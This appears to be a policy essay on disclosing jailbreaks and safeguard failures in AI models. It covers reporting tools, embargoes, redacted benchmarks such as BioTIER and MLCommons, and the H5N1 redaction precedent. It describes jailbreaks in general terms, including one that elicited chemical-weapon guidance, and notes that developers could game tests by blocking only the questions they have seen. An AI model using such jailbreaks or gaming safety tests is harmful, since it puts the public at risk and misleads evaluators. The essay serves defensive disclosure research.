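The report would then go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send it to everyone who might need to act, including developers, hosting services, companies that build apps on the model and government agencies. The public would get it after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Longpre and Appel don't suggest a default length, say what counts as sensitive, or explain when the centre should grant an extension. Jailbreaks for biological weapons are surely sensitive, so the proposal leaves the length of the embargo unspecified for the findings where it matters most.

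FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working tool for the reporting and routing parts of this plan. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems and, in the summer of 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academics. Some security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found. The survey found scattered channels, inconsistent forms and little guidance for reporters on material that is illegal even to possess. Recipients also said they need to know whether a reporter has gone public or is about to, but only CERT/CC's form and one of Google's include this question.

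FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total, but shows only the relevant ones, because reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise it produces a machine-readable file that the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The tool suggests recipients based on the model named.

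This saves reporters from filling out five different forms to tell five companies about one jailbreak. It is less suited to findings that are dangerous in themselves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls. The opening questions divert only child abuse material, so the reporter seems to be responsible for keeping accurate instructions for a pathogen away from recipients who don't need them.

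FLARE-AI doesn't set an embargo either, and Longpre and colleagues leave policymakers to consider how timelines should balance research incentives against harm. If a reporter sends the same file to several recipients, each may follow its own rules. CERT/CC would normally publish after 45 days if it took the case, while a developer might want much longer. In practice, the first recipient to publish would end the embargo for everyone. It is also too early to say whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

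### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. If CERT/CC had taken the case, its 45-day disclosure period would have ended by mid-December. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* and propose an independent clearinghouse. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and he reports that even his organisation gets no guarantee that a developer will act on a finding. Developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, and they set the repair schedule themselves.

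The clearinghouse would accept reports all year from outside researchers and users after checking who they are. It would also grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous. Developers now grade reports about their own models and have an interest in scoring them low.

Third, the clearinghouse would coordinate repairs. It would alert all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a "limited embargo", and help developers share fixes. For example, it might host a secure collection of jailbreaks that developers could use to train their classifiers. Finally, after the embargo, it would help researchers publish their work with credit, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

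Those statistics may be the most useful part of the proposal. A developer that takes four months to make repairs would look bad next to one that takes a week, and the public could make that comparison without seeing any prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also combine coordinated disclosure with redaction. After the embargo ends, they would let confidentiality agreements continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, while researchers could describe their work in general terms.

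Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would run the clearinghouse, how it would stay independent of the developers that help fund it, or who would decide whether a jailbreak is fixed. Even for ordinary software, Project Zero needed many messages to settle whether a flaw was fixed. A developer that ignores its email could also ignore a clearinghouse, unless the clearinghouse had some way to pressure it.

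### An embargo without a number

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the embargo only as a reasonable time to fix the problem. They mention that the older norm in software was a few months, but Project Zero and Anthropic have since decided this is too long. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, suggests 12 months for specific biological vulnerabilities. An evaluator with a new finding could cite a precedent for almost any period between one month and a year.

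The reasons behind the software deadlines suggest a fairly short period for closed models, because their users don't have to install anything and the extra weeks after a patch serve little purpose. Other people are also likely to rediscover many findings. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, which others could do too. How long a developer needs to repair a safeguard is a separate question, as is what an embargo can achieve for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

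However long the deadline, it gives an evaluator leverage only if the developer believes the evaluator will publish. Project Zero can credibly threaten to release the full details of a browser flaw. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves say that a powerful jailbreak isn't safe to post before the weakness is fixed, and a developer could reasonably guess that a responsible evaluator would never post one that helps with biological weapons. A threat to publish less is more believable. On day 45, the evaluator could release only the model's name, the word "biology", the measured rate and the date it told the developer.

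## The case for publishing the result and withholding the details

An evaluator who publishes the model's name, the word "biology" and the measured rate gives the public most of what it can use. The prompts and answers mainly help attackers, so supporters of redaction think the evaluator can keep them private permanently, even after the weakness is fixed. The name and rate also help an attacker choose a model, but they save little effort for plain requests, since anyone can ask several chatbots the same question.

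Another reason to withhold prompts is that public test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, but advises evaluators to keep part of every test set private for this reason.

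There is also reason to withhold some details from the developer, because a developer that receives every question could block those questions and nothing else. An evaluator can guard against this by sending Developer A 100 of the 200 questions and keeping the other 100. If the repaired model refuses 98% of the questions the developer has seen and 75% of the rest, the developer has mostly blocked specific questions rather than repaired the safeguard.

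### What the existing schemes release

Several organisations have written guidance on which parts of an evaluation to publish. The Frontier Model Forum sorts biological evaluations into its three tiers. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it wrote with other evaluation organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, and adds its own rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a 28-item checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology, but its approach to sensitive details would suit safeguard tests too.

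| Scheme | Public | Withheld | Who can see the withheld part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Research question, field, general method, headline results, one example question, usually the model's name | Detailed methods and threat scenarios, specific vulnerabilities | Trusted experts and agencies see the methods; only those who must act see the vulnerabilities |
| SecureBio, under AEF-1 | Tests run, settings, results, model versions, length of access, funding | Hazardous material, protected intellectual property, some test questions | Developers see the report early, but not the scoring information for private tests |
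| STREAM | Number of questions, scoring, model version, active safeguards, uncertainty, human comparison, one example question | Details that would help misuse | An independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen them |
| ISED | Purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | Dangerous questions, jailbreak methods, part of the test set | Developers and trusted bodies such as government institutes |

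The Frontier Model Forum bases how much to publish on the result. Some experts think a developer should show more of its evidence when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the evidence reveals little that an attacker could use. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish only an overall risk level. This makes sense as a precaution, but it means the public learns least about the models that pose the most risk.

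SecureBio's rules partly make up for this by requiring it to say whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. Readers then know whether they can judge the conclusions on the published evidence or must take them partly on trust. The statement takes one sentence and reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

SecureBio also has a written test for hazardous material. It withholds anything that falls within the refusal set of its own benchmark, BioTIER, or that academics, civil society groups and governments advise it to withhold. A rule like this makes it harder to redact a passage just because it is embarrassing. SecureBio applies its own definition of danger, though it developed the underlying categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others.

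McCaslin and colleagues show how much a reader can still learn from a redacted test question. Their example asks for a laboratory protocol, with the pathogen and the key steps blacked out. The reader can still see the type of task, the length of each missing passage, and the question's difficulty, which is about average for the test. A developer that leaves out sensitive details loses no marks as long as an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen them and adds a statement to the report.

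Developers have left out many details that would not help an attacker. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the checklist existed. All three reports failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria, even partially, and none gave an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without making clear whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

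One of the missing details, how the answer format might affect the scores, was harmless to disclose. On a virology test by SecureBio, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated the format it used but not its possible effect on the scores. An evaluator can explain that effect in full while keeping every question secret.

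### BioTIER publishes names and rates

BioTIER is the clearest example of this approach applied to named models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt had to win approval in three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues divide them into three sets:

- 249 prompts on the topics most relevant to a catastrophe, which models should refuse for nearly everyone
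- 149 prompts on dual-use research, which models should refuse for the general public but could answer for verified scientists
- 144 prompts on harmless biology, some of them deliberately close to dangerous topics, which models should always answer

A model could get a perfect score on the 398 dangerous prompts by refusing everything, so the test also includes harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most dangerous prompts but also answered the fewest harmless ones (76.3%). Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and many of these refused few of the dangerous ones. But stricter refusals don't always make a model less useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more of the dangerous prompts in July 2026 than in May, while its score on the harmless ones barely changed. Readers can see all of this from two published scores per model.

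The published refusal rates also show a large gap between open-weight and closed models. The strictest open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused only 47.1% of the dangerous prompts. The strictest closed models refused far more, but OpenAI's older GPT-4 series refused only about 11% to 26%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability, and concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if a permissive open-weight model is almost as capable.

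A ranking like this could help an attacker choose a model, and the Frontier Model Forum warns against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones. But BioTIER's data suggest that the ranking helps only slightly. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model, alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and a combination of six models answered 388. Several other models refused only about a tenth of the prompts, so an attacker who had never heard of the ranking could do nearly as well with one of them. The ranking also doesn't show which model gives the most accurate help, which is what a capable attacker would want to know.

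Marshall and colleagues replaced the name of one theme with a code. Attackers would have learned much more from the name. Even among the four strictest models, that theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts they answered. Marshall and colleagues disclosed that the gap exists and how widespread it is, which should worry any developer enough to ask for the details.

AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request the prompts from SecureBio, and organisations with a record in AI safety research can request the data. At least one developer has tested its own model on the benchmark. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model responded as expected to 97.2% of the harmless prompts, while the comparison models did so for 97.7% to 100%. Those figures fit SecureBio's finding that most models rarely refuse harmless questions. SecureBio withholds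 a further set of prompts so that it can check whether a developer with access has trained on the rest.

### MLCommons withholds the rate for each hazard

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, decided to publish less. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight open-weight models on 264 prompts covering eleven kinds of harm, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction. Each prompt was sent plainly and then again with known jailbreaks. With the jailbreaks, the average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

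Maple and colleagues published each model's overall grade and how much jailbreaks worsened its behaviour, but they averaged the results for each kind of harm across all eight models. A reader can learn that a named model does badly under attack and that the models as a group do worse on weapons, but not how the named model does on weapons. The prompts, code and list of specific jailbreaks are also private. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers.

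Most supporters of redaction want to publish a named model's rate in a particular hazard area, and SecureBio does so for biology. Maple and colleagues withheld these rates, partly because they considered every disclosure irreversible. They judged each disclosure by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For each kind of harm, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible it could be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or physical materials.

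They reached different conclusions about the two areas they examined most closely. For weapons, where specialised knowledge is a major obstacle to attackers, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the average across models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish each model's result in a later version, because child-safety experts told them the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Both harms are extremely serious, but in the second case a specific group could say how it would use the results.

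Maple and colleagues also adopted a member organisation's suggestion that MLCommons publish a named model's result for a particular kind of harm only with a margin of error. The benchmark can't yet provide one, so they withheld these results for all eleven kinds of harm, including the less dangerous ones.

One problem is the small sample, which has only 24 original prompts for each kind of harm. If a model gives unsafe responses to 6 of 24 prompts, its measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. Running the same 24 prompts through several jailbreaks produces more responses but doesn't make the prompts more representative.

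The automated judges also make more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable, and they tend to mark safe responses as unsafe. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe responses is 2%, and the judges catch all of them but also flag 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate would be 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.05), or about 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. The judges output only "violating" or "non-violating", without indicating which verdicts are doubtful.

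The condition is good for any evaluator that names a model, because the developer will dispute the weakest number in the report. In the example of Model A and Model B, the evaluator can state a range of 24% to 36% and describe how it checked the judging. The argument from irreversibility is less convincing. MLCommons can publish a withheld result later, but it can't undo a hospital's purchase of a weak model in the meantime.

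### Leaving out the model's name

Some evaluators publish rates without saying which model each one belongs to. The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, did this in the assessment of four leading models that Bowen and colleagues describe. A government can learn from such a report that leading models as a group have weak safeguards, and other researchers can use it to compare test methods.

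Leaving the models unnamed does much less for buyers and puts little pressure on developers. If one of four unnamed models does badly, every developer can imply that the result belongs to somebody else, and the three that did well get no credit. Schneier's argument about incentives depends on customers knowing whose product has the flaw. MLCommons found a better compromise for its less precise results by naming all eight models and hiding only the connection between each model and each kind of harm.

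A model left unnamed may not stay anonymous. When an evaluator has tested only a few leading models, the test dates and a few remarks about features can narrow down the candidates. If the weakness appears with plain requests, a reader with suitable questions can test each candidate and compare how often it appears. Leaving out the name protects best when the weakness is a jailbreak that is hard to reproduce, but in that case the evaluator could name the model and withhold the jailbreak instead.

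The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious and would share an anonymous finding of an exploitable weakness only within trusted networks. That seems too strict for a finding that leaves out both the model and the method, since attackers already assume that some models are weak. Its caution is more useful in deciding when to name a model. If an evaluator with early access finds a serious weakness before the model is released, the public loses little if the evaluator waits until release to name the model. By then the developer may have fixed the weakness, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

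### Announcing only that a weakness exists

Anthropic (2026) disclosed even less in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The finding is about cryptography, not the safeguards of an AI model, but the statement is an example of disclosing little more than the existence of a weakness.

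Anthropic had been far more open in the summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks its researchers found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. None of those attacks affected a system in use. Because the December weaknesses affect cryptography that is in use, it is sensible to say less about them.

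The public first heard from the US government that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Three agencies announced this on 2 December and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the same day one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that should withstand quantum computers.

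Two days before that, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. Because the NSA gave no details, outsiders couldn't tell whether it meant the same research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). People online speculated that RSA, a very common form of encryption, was broken, or that banks were days from being exposed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, attributes this speculation to the lack of details.

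Better timing would have prevented some confusion without helping an attacker. By 5 December the companies were willing to say that the weaknesses didn't affect the post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with Anthropic's earlier papers. If the NSA had said both on 2 December, people would at least have stopped mixing up the two discoveries. An evaluator that withholds nearly everything should still say from the start how serious the finding is and what it doesn't affect.

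The announcement was still useful because organisations could switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing which older algorithm was weak. But someone who hears that an unnamed AI model gives dangerous help with biology can't switch to a safer model without knowing which ones are safe. Announcing a weakness without naming the model makes sense only when there is a precaution that works for all models.

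### What vetted reviewers can check

The main objection to redaction is that readers have to trust the evaluator's claims without seeing the evidence, as with the chatbot conversations that Esvelt considered too dangerous to share. Supporters reply that vetted reviewers can check the withheld material.

The cryptography case shows how much credibility a reviewer's confirmation can add. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the discovery was new and "valid". This made it much harder to dismiss the weakness as an AI company's publicity stunt. But Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, so outsiders still couldn't judge how severe the weakness was.

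Some claims are also easier to check than others, as the cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out about the attacks from July. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The attack on AES is a subtler improvement in speed, which is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

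A reviewer with the prompts can check a model's refusal rate by running the test again, provided the model hasn't changed. Since the rate can change within weeks, the reviewer also needs the original responses, with dates and model versions. MLCommons keeps records of this kind. Without such records, a developer that had quietly repaired its model could say the evaluator got the number wrong.

A specialist needs to judge whether the answers are accurate, but doesn't have to read all of them. Suppose the evaluator in the example says that all 60 of Model A's answers contain correct technical information, but 6 of them don't. A reviewer who reads 20 answers at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 6. Reading a sample also limits how much dangerous material the evaluator has to share.

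Neither kind of check establishes uplift, the main point in dispute over the conversations in the New York Times. But full publication wouldn't establish it either, which weakens the objection to redaction on this point.

The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of reviewers. So far, outside review of MLCommons' jailbreaks has included a review by a member organisation, which is better than none but not fully independent. SecureBio decides who can have its prompts, and its preference for organisations with a record in AI safety research may exclude people who doubt that the risk is serious, whose agreement would persuade a sceptical reader. To address this, an evaluator could let the developer nominate one qualified reviewer, choose another itself, and publish both reviewers' conclusions.

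Vetting is difficult, as the people who tried to redact two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 found. Marshall and colleagues list the problems in verifying scientists who want fuller answers from AI models: people share credentials, impostors can fake them, and an institution can confirm someone's identity but not their intentions. Reviewers of a single finding are easier to vet, because two or three are enough and the evaluator can show them the material in person instead of sending a copy.

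## How the redaction of the H5N1 papers was tried and abandoned

In December 2011, the US government asked two teams of scientists to publish their findings on H5N1 bird flu without explaining how to repeat the work. Officials promised a secure way to send the missing details to people who needed them. By the end of March they still didn't have one, and the government's advisers recommended publishing both papers with the methods included.

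H5N1 mainly infects birds and very rarely spreads from one person to another. *Biological Security* (2012), the transcript of an April hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 576 human cases since 2003, 339 of them fatal. The true death rate is disputed because the count leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor, as Holtcamp notes in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012).

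Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. Until then, nobody knew whether the virus could spread this way between mammals, so the result alone was important to anyone preparing for a pandemic.

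### A board that could only advise

Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. Ehrlich (2014) recalls in *H5N1* that someone showed the manuscripts to national security staff at the White House, who took their concerns to the health department. The department asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists, lawyers and public health experts. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member.

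*Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* report reprinted by *Scientific American*, describes a long and secret review. On 12 October, eight board members began receiving the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and for five and a half weeks they argued in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. In 2005 it had advised full publication of two papers on recreating the 1918 flu virus.

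Holtcamp reports that the board's members voted unanimously for redaction. However, Keim (2012), who was the board's acting chair, told senators in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* that the members unanimously opposed full publication but split over whether to recommend redacted papers instead.

Board members explained their reasons in an article reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of publishing everything. They thought the basic result would be enough to warn the world that such a virus might arise naturally, while the methods could help someone make one. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat. Another member, the public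 health researcher Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the details back after publication. MLCommons later withheld some of its AI results for the same reason.

The board could not enforce its recommendations. NIH described them as "non-binding" when it announced them on 20 December. Under US policy, the government can stop publication of the basic research it funds only by classifying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Each team had also chosen a journal based outside the country where it did the experiments, so no single government had authority over both the work and its publication.

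The plan therefore depended on the scientists and editors agreeing to it. Both did, though the scientists were reluctant. But *Science* wanted the government to set out in writing how it would give the details to "all those responsible scientists who request it". The government had to build a system that could serve a large and open-ended group of people while two finished papers waited.

### A pause, and a meeting in Geneva

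On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 spread more easily. They later extended the pause into 2013. It covered only new experiments, but the journals also held back the papers while governments and scientists discussed what to do.

The WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and heard from the researchers. They then considered how a system for sharing the redacted details would work. Somebody would have to decide who qualified for access, choose an organisation to run the system, deliver the details securely, and keep them secret afterwards.

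The group could not see how to get the redacted details quickly to the people who needed them, because those people worked in many countries and many kinds of organisation, and the relevant national and international laws were complicated. Some participants added that redaction would achieve little, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. It preferred full publication, once there was a plan for explaining the work to the public and laboratory safety had been reviewed.

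Scientific American describes the participants as mostly academic flu researchers. They were well qualified to judge who needed the data and whether an expert could reconstruct it, but less qualified to judge whether someone would misuse it. Some also had a direct interest in publication. Still, the group included people from countries where H5N1 was circulating, and health officials in those countries were among those who would have had to wait for the full data if the papers had been redacted.

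### Two votes on 30 March

NIH asked the board to review the papers again in their revised form. The members met on 29 and 30 March and began by reading the new versions in silence for two hours. They later questioned Fouchier for about two hours, and intelligence officials gave them a classified briefing.

The 18 voting members present unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. Keim told the Senate committee that the experiments carried different risks, because Kawaoka had built his on a less dangerous virus while Fouchier had altered the wild one directly.

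Even so, the board's recommendation to publish included a small redaction. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the NSABB asked Fouchier for scientific clarifications and told him to keep certain additional information out of the paper. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that this was an unpublished result he had mentioned at the meeting. This redaction was easy to carry out because the material wasn't in the manuscript and nobody had promised to share it.

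The US government accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

### Why the board changed its mind

The board reversed its position partly because the work looked less dangerous than it had in the autumn. Ferrets had not died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Many people believed they had, and the editor of *Science* wanted the revised paper to correct this clearly, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). Most of the board concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly deadly to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air, and did not expect the papers to enable misuse in the near term. The classified briefing also gave many members the impression that full publication would add little to the risk.

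This evidence was not conclusive. Keim told senators that the teams had used fairly few ferrets and that the biology remained uncertain. Board member David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later tested a chatbot under a confidentiality agreement, voted against Fouchier's paper. He saw no new data that convinced him the altered virus was less dangerous than the wild one.

The majority also thought the details could help protect people, because health officials might use them to spot worrying changes in wild viruses and decide which vaccines to stockpile. If that was right, officials needed the same details that the board had wanted to withhold. But the majority admitted that more research was needed to confirm these benefits.

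Inglesby (2012), in *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD*, doubted that the benefits would come soon. He directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and was not on the board. He found that only 2,934 relevant genetic sequences had been added to the main database in eight years, out of millions of H5N1 infections in birds, people and other animals. Laboratories could take months or years to analyse a sample. If they found a worrying change in a flock, officials would kill the birds, as they already did with any infected flock.

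Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the work, replied that research often becomes useful gradually and shouldn't need an immediate application. Inglesby agreed as a general rule, but pointed out that supporters of these experiments had claimed urgent practical benefits. He had the better argument on that narrower point. The surveillance case justified letting some laboratories see the details, but it did not show that everyone had to see them at once.

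The details still had to reach those laboratories. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick system for selective release. A foreign health ministry that received the details might presumably have to give them to anyone who asked. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

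Redaction also caused a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO member states had agreed on rules for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a decision to keep information from them. US intelligence officials warned the board that withholding the papers could damage fragile international arrangements.

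By the time the members voted, they could only recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who voted to publish both, called the lack of a sharing mechanism a major factor in the reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012).

The official explanations give much less weight to the failure to build a sharing system. In a short public statement, the NSABB (2012) attributes the change to the lower risk of immediate misuse, the value for surveillance and the need for global cooperation. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, also cites surveillance and the low risk of direct misuse, and does not mention the failure.

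The votes suggest that both explanations are partly right. The difference in danger can explain why one paper passed unanimously and the other lost a third of the votes, but the missing mechanism can't, because it affected both papers equally. The drop in danger, however, doesn't explain why redaction was no longer an option for Fouchier's paper, which still worried members on both sides. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. The reversal shouldn't be read as a judgment that redaction was wrong in principle, especially since the board used the same report to urge the government to build a sharing system quickly for future cases. The six dissenters supported that request.

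### How the restrictions brought in export controls

Agreeing to redact the papers created some of the legal problems that made redaction impractical. Export controls cover information as well as equipment, but they normally exempt basic research. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit who could see their methods, US and Dutch controls applied, and the scientists could no longer discuss the details freely with colleagues abroad.

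The controls even hindered the board's own review. The organisers needed special licences from the US and Dutch governments before foreign experts at the March meeting could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to give them back.

The Dutch government kept its restrictions in place after the board changed its mind. In early April, Fouchier apologised to a meeting in London for not being able to discuss his work in detail. He had also not sent his revised paper to *Science*. He told NPR that the journal would have a constitutional right to publish the paper once he formally submitted it, and that the Dutch government wanted to use export control to prevent that. Fouchier and his lawyers thought the work was exempt as basic research. The government called a meeting for 23 April to consider the question.

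*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014) says that the Dutch demand for an export licence delayed publication and complicated redaction. The demand also shows how little the American board controlled, since the board could only offer advice about Fouchier's paper, while the Dutch government could stop him from sending it abroad, at least for a time.

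### The case against publishing Fouchier's paper

The six members who opposed publication looked at the same data as the majority, but they thought Fouchier's altered virus was probably as dangerous as the wild one and that his paper would help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted that it would do much for surveillance soon, and thought that officials who concentrated on the changes Fouchier had found might overlook different ones arising in nature.

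Inglesby's main concern was the size of the possible disaster. Seasonal flu infects a billion people or more each year. If an altered H5N1 spread as widely and killed only 0.6% of the people it infected, about a hundredth of the recorded death rate, around six million people would die. Publication would also encourage more laboratories to repeat the work, making accidents more likely. About nine years earlier, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and China had accidentally infected themselves with SARS in high-security laboratories, although everyone knew how dangerous that virus was.

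Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, also objected to how the board had reached its decision. CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes, reported on his leaked letter to NIH in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He argued that NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers that would produce a reversal, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. He said the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and had a stake in the outcome. He also said that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken and that the classified briefing had left out the risk from careless researchers.

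NIH rejected almost all of this. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises a reply from NIH's Amy Patterson, who wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week beforehand and had not commented on it. She said that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented the surveillance perspective, and that many board members had found the briefing thorough.

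Keim's testimony to the Senate committee supports parts of both accounts. He agreed that the witness list was biased, but thought experienced scientists could allow for this when questioning other scientists. He was less comfortable about the intelligence briefing. The supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing, so members had to take its conclusions largely on faith when deciding whether the two papers should be published only in redacted form.

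### How well the comparison with AI holds

The H5N1 case looks like a warning against publishing a model's name and failure rate while keeping the prompts private, because the board tried something very similar and gave up within months. Most of the obstacles the board faced are smaller for an AI finding, but a few are larger.

The redaction had no natural end because no developer could fix H5N1 and so make the methods safe to release. Governments could prepare better vaccines and watch the virus more closely, but this would take years. By contrast, Developer A in the earlier example can change its model, and if the change works, the exact prompts lose much of their value to an attacker. A finding about the open-weight Model B is closer to the H5N1 case.

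Most of the board thought that health officials needed the same details a potential attacker would, whereas buyers and regulators of AI models can act on a model's name and failure rate even if the prompts are withheld.

Far fewer people need the full details of a weakness in a named AI model than needed those in the H5N1 papers. H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries, and the potential users of the details included public health laboratories, animal health services and vaccine researchers. An evaluator who finds that one closed model answers dangerous questions may need to send the full file only to its developer and two or three reviewers. Even a jailbreak that affects the whole industry concerns a fairly short list of companies and agencies, most of them easy to identify.

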